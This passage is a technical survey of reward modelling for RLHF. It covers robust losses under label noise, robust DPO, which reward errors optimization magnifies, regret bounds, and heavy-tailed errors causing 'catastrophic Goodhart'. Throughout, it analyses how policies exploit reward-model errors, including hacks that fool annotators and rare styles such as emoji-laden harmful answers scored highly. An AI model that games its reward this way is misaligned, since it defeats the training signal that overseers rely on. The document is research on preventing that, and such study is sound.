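Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label all of those correctly but mislabel 45% of the rest. A reward model that always favors GPT-4 is wrong on 20% of pairs but disagrees with only 11% of the labels. Another model is wrong on only 10% of pairs, all ones GPT-4 should win, but disagrees with 19% of the labels. When margins are large, the average sigmoid loss is close to the fraction of labels a model disagrees with, so it is lower for the worse model.

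A symmetric loss weights each pair by 1 − 2ε, where ε is that pair's flip rate. If a kind of reward hack fools annotators more than half the time, the weight is negative and training favors the hack. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real flip rates vary, since annotators are more likely to confuse similar answers.

### Tests on digits and language models

Nishimori and colleagues first tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the digit itself as the true reward. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley–Terry model, flipped a share of them and trained a small network for 100 passes. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five seeds.

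| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses have a large advantage at every flip rate above zero. Their small lead without flips may also come from label noise, since Bradley–Terry sampling produces labels that contradict the digits in about 9% of pairs. The unhinged loss is just as symmetric but much less accurate on clean data, so symmetry alone doesn't make a loss good. Training for a hundred passes gives the network far more opportunity to memorize wrong labels than the single pass common for reward models.

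The language-model experiments trained policies directly, using each loss in place of the logistic loss in DPO. They trained Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct for one pass on 20,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
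| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |
| Logistic–sigmoid mixture | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |

The differences are much smaller than on MNIST. The sigmoid loss beats DPO by 2.5 and 5.2 points when 40% of the labels are flipped, but about half of that lead is present without added flips. The ten random seeds varied only the sampling of answers, so the reported spread leaves out differences between training runs.

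### Label smoothing and the cap on rewards

Flipping each label at random with probability ε turns a true preference probability p into (1 − 2ε)p + ε, which can't exceed 1 − ε. With unlimited data and a model that can match these noisy probabilities, the logistic loss recovers their log-odds, so no margin between compared answers exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε). At a flip rate of 10%, the cap is log 9, or about 2.2, and true margins of 1, 2, 5 and 10 become 0.78, 1.42, 2.14 and 2.20. At 40%, the cap is 0.41.

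This compression can change the ranking. In the earlier four-answer example, the logistic loss recovered the true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6 exactly. With 10% of labels flipped, it ranks the best answer below the answer worth 4, placing them 2.18 and about 2.83 above the lowest, respectively.

Label smoothing imposes the same kind of cap on purpose. It replaces the label 1 with 1 − c, which gives the loss

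(1 − c)·f(z) + c·f(−z),

where f is the logistic loss. Even a unanimous pair then has a finite best margin, log((1 − c)/c). Unlike the labels in iterative data smoothing, these stay fixed during training. Smoothing keeps scores from diverging, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips. With 10% flips and c = 0.1, the cap drops from 2.2 to 1.5.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the bias by subtracting the reversed loss instead of adding it:

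[(1 − ε)·f(z) − ε·f(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

This equals the clean loss f(z) when averaged over random label flips. With unlimited data and the correct ε, the cap disappears and the loss recovers the true log-odds, including the rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6. The same correction works for a separate reward model.

On a single pair, however, the new loss has no minimum. Since f(−z) = f(z) + z for the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to

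f(z) − ε·z/(1 − 2ε),

which falls without limit as the margin grows. At ε = 0.1, the slope never becomes shallower than −0.125. At a margin of 5, training pushes about 20 times as hard as under the ordinary logistic loss. Opposing labels can stop the growth, but only if at least 10% of the labels on a pair disagree with the majority (at exactly 10%, the best margin is still infinite). Most pairs have only one label, so this rarely happens.

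The debiased loss also pushes harder in the wrong direction on each flipped pair, because its correction works only on average. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance of the loss, before division by 1 − 2ε, is ε(1 − ε) times the squared difference between f(z) and f(−z). That difference is the margin, so the variance grows with the square of the margin. Their guarantees assume bounded scores. Their bound implies that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels, or 1.6 times as much when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as much when 40% are.

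The methods were tested on writing positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40% of the labels flipped. The table shows the mean reward after training.

| Method | Clean labels, logistic | Noisy labels, logistic | Noisy labels, smoothed | Noisy labels, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

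Smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model, while debiasing helped both. Later comparisons were less favorable to debiasing. On multilingual dialogue with 40% of labels flipped, Fujisawa and colleagues found that robust DPO won 57.4% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model, and plain DPO won 58.0%. Nishimori and colleagues also found almost no difference between the two. But the robust loss in their appendix has a plus sign instead of a minus, which would make it a rescaled form of label smoothing, so their result may not apply to the debiased loss.

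A bounded alternative models the flips directly with the loss −log[(1 − 2ε)·σ(z) + ε], where ε is the flip rate. At ε = 0.1, the loss can't exceed about 2.3, but it still recovers the true log-odds with unlimited data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses this form with a separate flip rate for each pair. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that noisy feedback alone generally doesn't determine these rates, and uses a small set of clean labels to estimate them.

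### When a correct label looks like noise

Suppose a reward model scores a reward hack 8 points above an honest answer, and five correct labels in a large dataset favor the honest answer. Each of these pairs has a margin of −8. A mislabeled pair has the same margin if the model correctly scores the better answer 8 points higher. A loss that depends only on the margin is therefore the same in both cases.

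The slope of the logistic loss at −8 is almost −1, while that of the sigmoid loss is −0.0003. The five labels together are strong evidence, since if each had an independent 10% chance of being flipped, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. But their combined gradient under the sigmoid loss is still tiny.

Ranking the hack correctly would still give the lowest sigmoid loss if the network could do it without doing worse on other pairs. When capacity is limited, misranking the hack can give a lower total loss. Misranking all five pairs that label the hack as worse adds at most 5 to the total sigmoid loss, so fixing six confident mistakes elsewhere lowers the total by more. Under the logistic loss, the five pairs add 40, and that amount keeps growing as the hack's score rises.

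Research on image classification has found evidence for both sides of this trade-off. With two classes, the sigmoid loss equals the mean absolute error up to a constant factor. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) finds that mean absolute error emphasizes uncertain examples and generally underfits, while cross-entropy emphasizes examples whose labels get low predicted probability and overfits noise. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) reports that networks learn common classes first and misclassify rare ones as common, so a high loss does not reliably identify a wrong label. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that existing remedies for label noise can have a substantial chance of failing on rare examples.

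For language models, the evidence is less direct. Fujisawa and colleagues propose Hölder-DPO, which multiplies each pair's influence by a power of the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. A flipped pair's influence therefore vanishes as that probability approaches zero. Under DPO, label smoothing and robust DPO, the influence levels off above zero, and under IPO it grows without limit. Hölder-DPO also flags suspected wrong labels. In a test with 40% of labels flipped, between 64% and 93% of the flagged labels were wrong, depending on a tuning parameter. The other 7% to 36% were correct labels that a filter would have discarded.

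Applied to HH, the method estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. Many of the removed pairs were harmful requests where both answers provided the information. Removing the flagged pairs raised win rates for all the methods tested, but an average win rate may not reflect the loss of a few pairs that usefully penalized rare behavior. Correcting suspicious labels is riskier than dropping them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reverses the update on pairs whose labels are probably flipped according to the model, which would strengthen a hack if the model were confidently wrong about it.

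Robust training can also lower performance when labels are clean. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO scored 55.0 on a public-health task without added noise, while two robust methods scored 40.0 and 35.3. With moderate noise, DPO fell to 45.0 and the robust methods scored 54.8 and 63.9. Nishimori and colleagues found no such drop for the sigmoid loss, but their average win rates do not isolate rare cases either.

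*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) is the closest real counterpart to the five warnings. Its attack searches for answers that are probably poor but outscore ordinary ones. The method then adds about 1,000 pairs with these answers marked as rejected and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Because each new model starts without having learned to favor these answers, the pairs' margins begin near zero, where the sigmoid loss is steepest. A model trained with a bounded loss might therefore have learned from them too, but the experiment did not compare losses.

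Adding correctly labeled examples of hacking doesn't always prevent it, whatever the loss. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes adding about 15,000 pairs aimed at known exploits to the original 30,000 or so. The policy still hacked the retrained reward model, mostly in new ways. *HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model's weights directly instead of training with a loss. It uses a small set of matched good and hacked answers to find directions in the model's internal representation that are associated with hacking, then removes them from the final layer's weights. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness to hacking more than fine-tuning did.

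## Which reward errors optimization magnifies

At beta = 0.1, overrating any answer by 1 multiplies its weight in the KL-penalized solution by about 22,000. How much this changes the policy depends on how much weight the answer had to begin with.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give three answers, with true rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0. With accurate scores and beta = 0.1, the optimized policy picks the best answer 99.3% of the time and has an expected true reward of 1.997. Overrating the worst answer by 1 lowers the expected true reward by less than 0.0001, because the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to pick the best answer as the worst. Overrating the second-best answer by 1 lowers the expected true reward to 1.50.

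In general, a small error e in the score of answer y changes the policy's expected true reward by about

π(y) · (r*(y) − J) · e/beta,

where π is the optimized policy, r*(y) is the answer's true reward and J is the policy's expected true reward. An error therefore matters most if the policy often gives the answer and the answer is much better or worse than average.

A pairwise loss can't account for whether scores are high or low. It assigns the same penalty to scores of 9 and 8 as to scores of −8 and −9, although optimization selects for high scores, like those in the first pair. A score is high only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and a single pair doesn't show how its two answers compare with the rest.

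Pairs of excellent answers are also scarce. If both answers come independently from the reference policy, only one pair in 10,000 has both in the top 1%. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons would contain about ten such pairs.

Overrating bad answers usually does more damage than underrating good ones, because a policy can do without one good answer if there are many others. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for best-of-n with a reward model that only accepts or rejects answers. Suppose 20% of answers are correct, and the model accepts all of these plus 10% of the wrong ones. Then 71% of accepted answers are correct, and no value of n raises the success rate above that. If the model instead rejects half of the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, the success rate approaches 100% as n grows. The theorem treats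 the two mistakes separately, but a model that makes both has a maximum success rate of 56%. Underrating good answers therefore also does harm that increasing n can't remove, if the model accepts some bad answers.

### Accuracy among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive how much each part of the score range matters. They assume that the true reward of the reference policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that it equals an answer's chance of beating a random one. The proxy score is a function f of the true reward that rearranges the answers without changing the overall distribution of scores. The KL divergence then depends only on beta, and the expected true reward after optimization is

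∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/beta) du / (beta · (exp(1/beta) − 1)),

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of answers with proxy score u. This is an average of true rewards with weights that grow exponentially with the proxy score. At beta = 0.1, the top tenth of the scores has 63% of the weight and the bottom half has 0.7%.

Zhang and colleagues plot the results for proxies that reverse the order of part of the range. The table lists the formula's values for five cases. These values are also win rates against the reference policy. The KL divergences at the four values of beta are 0.04, 0.65, 1.30 and 3.61.

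| Proxy | Pairs ranked correctly | beta = 1 | beta = 0.2 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Worst half reversed | 75% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Best half reversed | 75% | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Worst 90% reversed | 19% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Best 10% reversed | 99% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

When the proxy reverses the order of the best half, the win rate rises and then falls, as in overoptimization. Under strong optimization, a proxy that ranks only 19% of pairs correctly beats one that ranks 99% correctly, because its few correct rankings are at the top.

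The two half-reversed proxies are mirror images and produce the same distribution of margins. If the labels depend only on differences in true reward, every loss that is a function of the margin gives both proxies the same average penalty, even though one leads to a win rate of 0.99 and the other to 0.51.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough to guide reinforcement learning. The second conclusion also requires the reward model to keep bad answers out of the top scores, which holds in all these patterns because the misplaced answers stay within their own part of the range. Suppose a proxy gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of answers and ranks all the others correctly. It orders 98% of pairs correctly, including every pair of good answers, but the win rate is 0.81 at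 beta = 0.1 and 0.37 at beta = 0.01. The theorem also assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, but reward models commonly score them differently because of their length or style.

Training a reward model to score the best answers accurately requires examples of excellent answers, which the policy rarely writes. Developers can take them from stronger models, but the reward model may then learn superficial features of those models' style. In one of the team's tests, adding 5,000 such answers to a Bradley–Terry reward model's training data did not help it guide the policy.

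The team used rubrics instead. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, a smaller model checks an answer against each one, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria the answer meets. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compares two strong answers and adds criteria that separate them. For example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until a new criterion required them to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating this step on the two highest-scoring answers focuses the rubric on what separates the best answers.

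The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base against these rubrics. The table gives its win rates against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1, and the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of strong answers (from Qwen3-8B) and weak ones (from the base model). All figures are percentages. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where they came from a wider set of leading models.

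| Pairs used for refinement | General | Health | Finance | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| 1 good | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| 1 great | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| 4 great | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| 4 great and diverse | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

Ties counted as errors, so accuracies below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than chance. The comparison between one good and one great pair fits the theory best. The great pair gave lower accuracy on weak answers but higher accuracy on strong ones, and the policy improved more in all three domains. The last row fits less well, because the policy improved again while accuracy on strong answers fell slightly.

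In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on unrefined rubrics or rubrics refined with one pair peaked early and declined quickly. With four diverse pairs, the decline came much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, but scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, which uses criteria from experts. The experiment changed the data and the kind of reward model, so it supports the importance of accuracy at the top but doesn't test whether a different loss could provide it.

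### Low test error and high regret

Test error is an average over the data, so it can be small even if the errors at the highest scores are large. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) examines when a small average error guarantees low regret. It defines error as the expected absolute difference between learned and true reward, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For an error level ε and a regret limit L, a data distribution is safe if fully optimizing every reward model with an error of at most ε gives a policy with regret below L.

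Their positive result is that any distribution that gives every possible answer some probability is safe when ε is small enough. For a single prompt, it is sufficient that

ε < L · D_min/√2,

where D_min is the probability of the least likely answer. With a million equally likely answers and L = 0.1, the error would have to be below 0.00000007. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 answers of ten tokens, so no language-model dataset could meet the condition. A better proof would not help much either, since the bound is tight up to a factor of √2.

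The negative result holds for any fixed ε. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and its answers have a total probability below ε in the data. The proof starts from the true reward and raises the score of those answers to the maximum, which makes the bad policy optimal. The average error stays below ε because the error on each answer can't exceed the full range. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no answers in common, every distribution is unsafe, because no distribution can give each of them a probability above ε.

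In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalize helpful answers to dangerous requests. A harmful answer could be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the training data. The reward model could score harmful answers in that style highly with almost no increase in its training error.

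A KL penalty makes such answers harder to reach but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer with probability δ, and all other answers are equally good. The optimized policy gives the bad answer half the time once its score is beta · log(1/δ) above the others. If δ is one in a million and beta is 0.1, a lead of about 1.4 points is enough.

If the bad answer is really 5 points worse than the rest, the reward model has overrated it by 6.4 points. But the answer appears in only two pairs per million, so the average logistic loss rises by just 0.000003, and even the average squared error of the scores rises by only about 0.00004. As δ shrinks, the lead the answer needs grows logarithmically, while its share of the data falls in proportion to δ.

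Fluri and colleagues prove that, in RLHF with a KL penalty, data from the reference policy are unsafe if, for every prompt, that policy gives a low enough probability to at least one bad answer. They also prove that if the reference policy is not already optimal for the regularized objective and the data cover every answer, a small enough error guarantees that the optimized policy improves on the reference policy.

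These are worst-case results, so one bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. A real network might score the emoji answer as harmful because the answer shares features with ordinary harmful ones. Fluri and his co-authors say it is still unknown how much such failures explain the errors seen in practice. Replacing one common training objective with another does not remove the problem, because these objectives are small whenever the average reward error is small. The choice of loss could still affect which of the many low-error reward models training finds.

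### Harmless and helpful errors under policy gradient

The worst case also assumes an optimizer that finds the bad answer. A training run that samples 300,000 answers has only a 26% chance of coming across a one-in-a-million answer if its probability doesn't change. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which errors matter for policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In their simplest setting, where answers share no features, the logit of answer y (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

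π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where r(y) is the proxy reward and V is the current policy's average proxy reward.

Under this rule, answers that score below the initial average generally lose probability, so errors in their scores hardly matter unless the answers are actually among the best. Errors on answers that the initial policy almost never gives also have little effect, because π(y) is tiny. Shang and colleagues prove that when errors are limited to such rare answers, training on the proxy gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. But the maximum initial probability their proof allows for these answers shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee weakens in long runs.

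The helpful errors underrate mediocre answers. In the simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. Suppose the initial probabilities are 1% for the best answer, 10% for the mediocre one and 89% for the rest. The average reward is −0.80, so the best answer's logit starts rising at a rate of 0.018 and the mediocre answer's at 0.16, about nine times as fast. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer's reward is then only about 0.2 above average and its probability is still small, so progress toward it nearly stops. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the policy moves directly to the best answer.

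Shang and colleagues prove that scoring the mediocre answer correctly can delay training by an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough. Training takes at least a constant multiple of p^(−14/13) with correct scores and at most a constant multiple of 1/p with the error, where p is the best answer's initial probability. The guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly, roughly tripling when p falls by a factor of a million. If the best and mediocre answers have similar features, raising the probability of one also raises that of the other, and the delay may not occur.

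The same mechanism makes some reward errors harmful even though they don't lead to reward hacking. A bad answer that is common at the start and gets a middling proxy reward can slow training.

To test whether these distinctions matter in practice, the team trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that doesn't count a misranked pair as an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would raise the true reward most, but its correlation with the actual gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that ranking accuracy is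 a strong guide for best-of-n but not sufficient for RLHF.

A second experiment used rule-based rewards. Qwen3-1.7B had to meet two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the model before training, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the model's initial probability of meeting each constraint doesn't fully determine the outcome.

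### Weighting the loss toward high-scoring answers

A loss designed for optimization would give extra weight to bad answers with high scores and to mistakes in ranking the best answers, and little weight to errors among answers that the policy will never produce. The optimized policy's probabilities provide such weights. Relative to the reference policy, they are proportional to exp(r/beta).

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyze a squared loss with these weights. Their model learns from noisy reward values instead of comparisons, and the true reward depends on a single direction in normally distributed data. They split training into two stages because sharp weights at the start would make the network fit a few misleading high-reward examples before it has learned the relevant feature. Once the network has learned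 that feature, a smaller beta concentrates the fit on the answers the policy will favor.

Sharper weights, which come from a smaller beta, need much more data. If the true reward has an ordinary quadratic peak, the sampling term in the bound on lost reward grows as beta^(−1.375) and shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of examples. Halving beta therefore requires about 45 times as much data to keep that term constant, even before counting a coverage factor that also depends on beta. The bound worsens if the weights come from an imperfect proxy, since they may concentrate on answers that the proxy overrates. The work is theoretical and includes no language-model experiments.

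Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a related idea to comparisons. After some reinforcement learning, they retrain the reward model on the original pairs and multiply each pair's logistic loss by

π(y_w)·π(y_l) / (π_ref(y_w)·π_ref(y_l)),

where y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected answers. They then continue training the policy against the new reward model. For a policy at the KL-penalized optimum, the weight is proportional to exp((r_w + r_l)/beta). The logistic loss depends on the difference between the two scores and the weight depends on their sum, which supplies the missing information about how high the pair stands.

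With unlimited data, this weighting changes the result only if the network can't represent the true rewards. Weighting also can't correct the score of an answer whose features appear in no comparison, as happens in Fluri and colleagues' worst cases.

Extreme weights also waste data. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, weighting answers by exp(r/beta) at beta = 0.5 reduces the effective sample size to 1.8% of the original. For their language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

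On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with two rounds of retraining. Much of this gain may come from a second change in the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest policy after each round instead of from the original one, letting the policy move further. In a single-seed comparison, PPO won 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Flattening the weights less gave no consistent improvement, with win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% at powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03.

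Another approach, LambdaLoss, comes from research on search engines and takes its weights from graded lists of answers. It weights each pair by how much swapping the two answers would change the quality of the whole ranking. An answer with grade g typically has a gain of 2^g − 1, so the gains for grades 4 and 3 differ by 8, compared with 1 for grades 1 and 0. A discount for lower ranks further emphasizes the top of the list. *TPO* (2024) reports better results on mathematics with LambdaLoss than with a pairwise logistic loss or a listwise one, and *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses it to align models across languages. Both train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

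Agrawal and colleagues target overrated answers by choosing which pairs to train on. They work with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Developers usually train these models to classify single steps as right or wrong, but 73% of the steps in one standard dataset are right, which encourages the model to accept too many. Agrawal and colleagues instead apply the logistic loss to pairs of a right and a wrong next step. The wrong steps include later steps from the same solution, presented too early.

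The share of wrong steps that the model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of right steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The pairwise loss alone, on a smaller dataset, lowered the share of accepted wrong steps to 61.1%, and extra data with the original loss lowered it only to 67.0%. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the new model solved 42.5% of GSM8K's mathematics problems, up from 31.2% with the old one, but it did slightly worse on two harder benchmarks. The method also discards pairs in which the wrong step outscores the right one because they are considered too hard to learn from, even though they contain the errors that optimization would magnify most.

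None of these experiments trains a language-model reward model with steep weights on high-scoring pairs. The closest, by Ackermann and colleagues, uses almost uniform weights.

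## Heavy-tailed and light-tailed reward errors

Suppose a group of bad answers has total probability δ under the reference policy. As in the one-in-a-million example, the group makes up half of a KL-penalized policy's output once its scores lead the rest by beta · log(1/δ). A lead of t is therefore enough if δ exceeds exp(−t/beta). So the danger from badly overrated answers depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly such answers become rarer as the overrating grows.

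### The two kinds of tail

A random quantity X has a heavy upper tail if

exp(s·x) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0.

A reward error X has a heavy tail if the product e^(sx) · P(X > x) is unbounded as x grows, for every s > 0. Its tail then shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The tail is light if the product stays bounded for at least one s > 0. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal, Pareto and Student's t distributions have heavy ones. The chance of a value above 10 is about 10^−23 for a standard normal distribution, 0.00005 for an exponential distribution with mean 1, and 0.001 for Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Raising the threshold to 20 divides the exponential chance by 22,000 but the Student's t chance by only 8.

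*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) uses a finer scale from extreme-value statistics. Above a high threshold, most distributions resemble a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape parameter ξ. A positive ξ means a power-law tail, zero means a tail that looks exponential, and a negative ξ means the quantity has a maximum. This scale doesn't exactly match the definition above, since the lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed but has ξ = 0. Estimating ξ takes many extreme values. If the true ξ is 0, an estimate from 100 values above the threshold has a standard error of 0.1.

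A reward model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, the scores count as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well up to very large values.

### Huge proxy reward at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. It proves that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

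The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Multiply the probabilities of all answers that score above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t, and scale down the rest. The answers above t score more than t on average, so the expected proxy reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)].

With a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The table gives the divergence in nats for c = 10 and three distributions of U. The expected proxy reward rises by 15 in the Student's t column and by 10 in the others.

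| Threshold t | Probability above t after the change | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.05 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 500,000 |

Other ways of raising the mean of a light-tailed reward require less KL divergence, but there is still a minimum. Raising the mean by 10 takes at least 7.6 nats for the exponential distribution and 50 for the normal.

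The same limit applies to the true reward if its tail is light. When V has a standard normal distribution, a policy at divergence d can raise its expected true reward by at most √(2d), which is 0.07 at a divergence of 0.0024. The policy in the last row therefore gains 15 points of proxy reward and almost no true reward, and it behaves like the reference policy 99.99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The outcome is no worse than without optimization, but the high proxy reward makes the optimization look very successful.

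The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum, so the policy that results depends on the training process. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow without limit, in which case the true reward could grow too. A training run must also sample an extreme answer before it can reinforce that answer. In the middle row of the table, answers above the threshold have a probability of about one in a billion under the reference policy, so a run that samples 300,000 answers would almost certainly miss them at first. If one did appear, its reward of more than 1,000 would be easy to notice.

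Some developers adjust beta during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this favors hacking when errors are heavy-tailed. They argue informally that once a few hacked answers supply most of the proxy reward, making those answers more extreme raises it a lot, while improving ordinary answers raises it only a little and uses up some of the allowed divergence.

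A different penalty, such as the Rényi divergence of order 2, can remove the problem. The construction multiplies the probability of some answers by an enormous factor, about 9 million in the middle row. The KL divergence averages only the logarithm of that factor, while the Rényi divergence averages the factor first and then takes the logarithm. In the Student's t column, the Rényi divergence rises from 11.4 nats in the middle row to 16.0 in the last, so the penalty grows as the answers become rarer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested penalties of this family on a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model's scores were heavy-tailed only after a power transformation or the addition of Weibull noise. With the added noise, the gold reward kept rising with the proxy reward throughout the range tested.

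### Light-tailed errors and the independence assumption

Light-tailed errors are harmless if the error X is independent of the true reward V. The optimized policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp((V + X)/beta), up to a constant. If V and X are independent under the reference policy, this factor splits into exp(V/beta) and exp(X/beta), and V has the same distribution as if the reward model had made no errors. Suppose both are normal, V with variance 1 and X with variance 4. At beta = 0.5, the expected true reward rises by 2, as it would with a perfect reward model. The expected error rises by 8, and the KL divergence is 10 nats instead of 2.

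Kwa and colleagues conclude that with independent light-tailed errors and no upper limit on V, the expected true reward grows without limit as beta goes to zero. They reach similar conclusions for a simpler form of optimization that keeps only answers with a proxy reward above a threshold t. If the error tail is lighter than every exponential, the expected true reward of the remaining answers grows without limit as t rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of V, the expected true reward returns to its original average, because a very high proxy reward most likely comes from a single huge error and is almost no evidence of quality. For example, with a standard normal V and Student's t errors with three degrees of freedom, the expected true reward is about 3/t for large t, or 0.1 at t = 30 and 0.01 at t = 300.

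Independence is hard to defend for a real reward model, because it would require the model to overrate excellent and terrible answers equally often and by equal amounts. A reward model that favors length violates it, since padding raises the score and lowers the quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption seems to fail in practice, and they show that a natural weaker one is not enough. In their counterexample, the true reward V is standard normal. Mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1, have normal errors with variance 4, and all others have accurate scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every quality level, yet very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre answers. The expected true reward therefore stops improving as the score threshold rises. The paper gives its limit as 0, but the correct limit is 1, because mediocre answers near the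 top of their range need slightly less error to pass the threshold.

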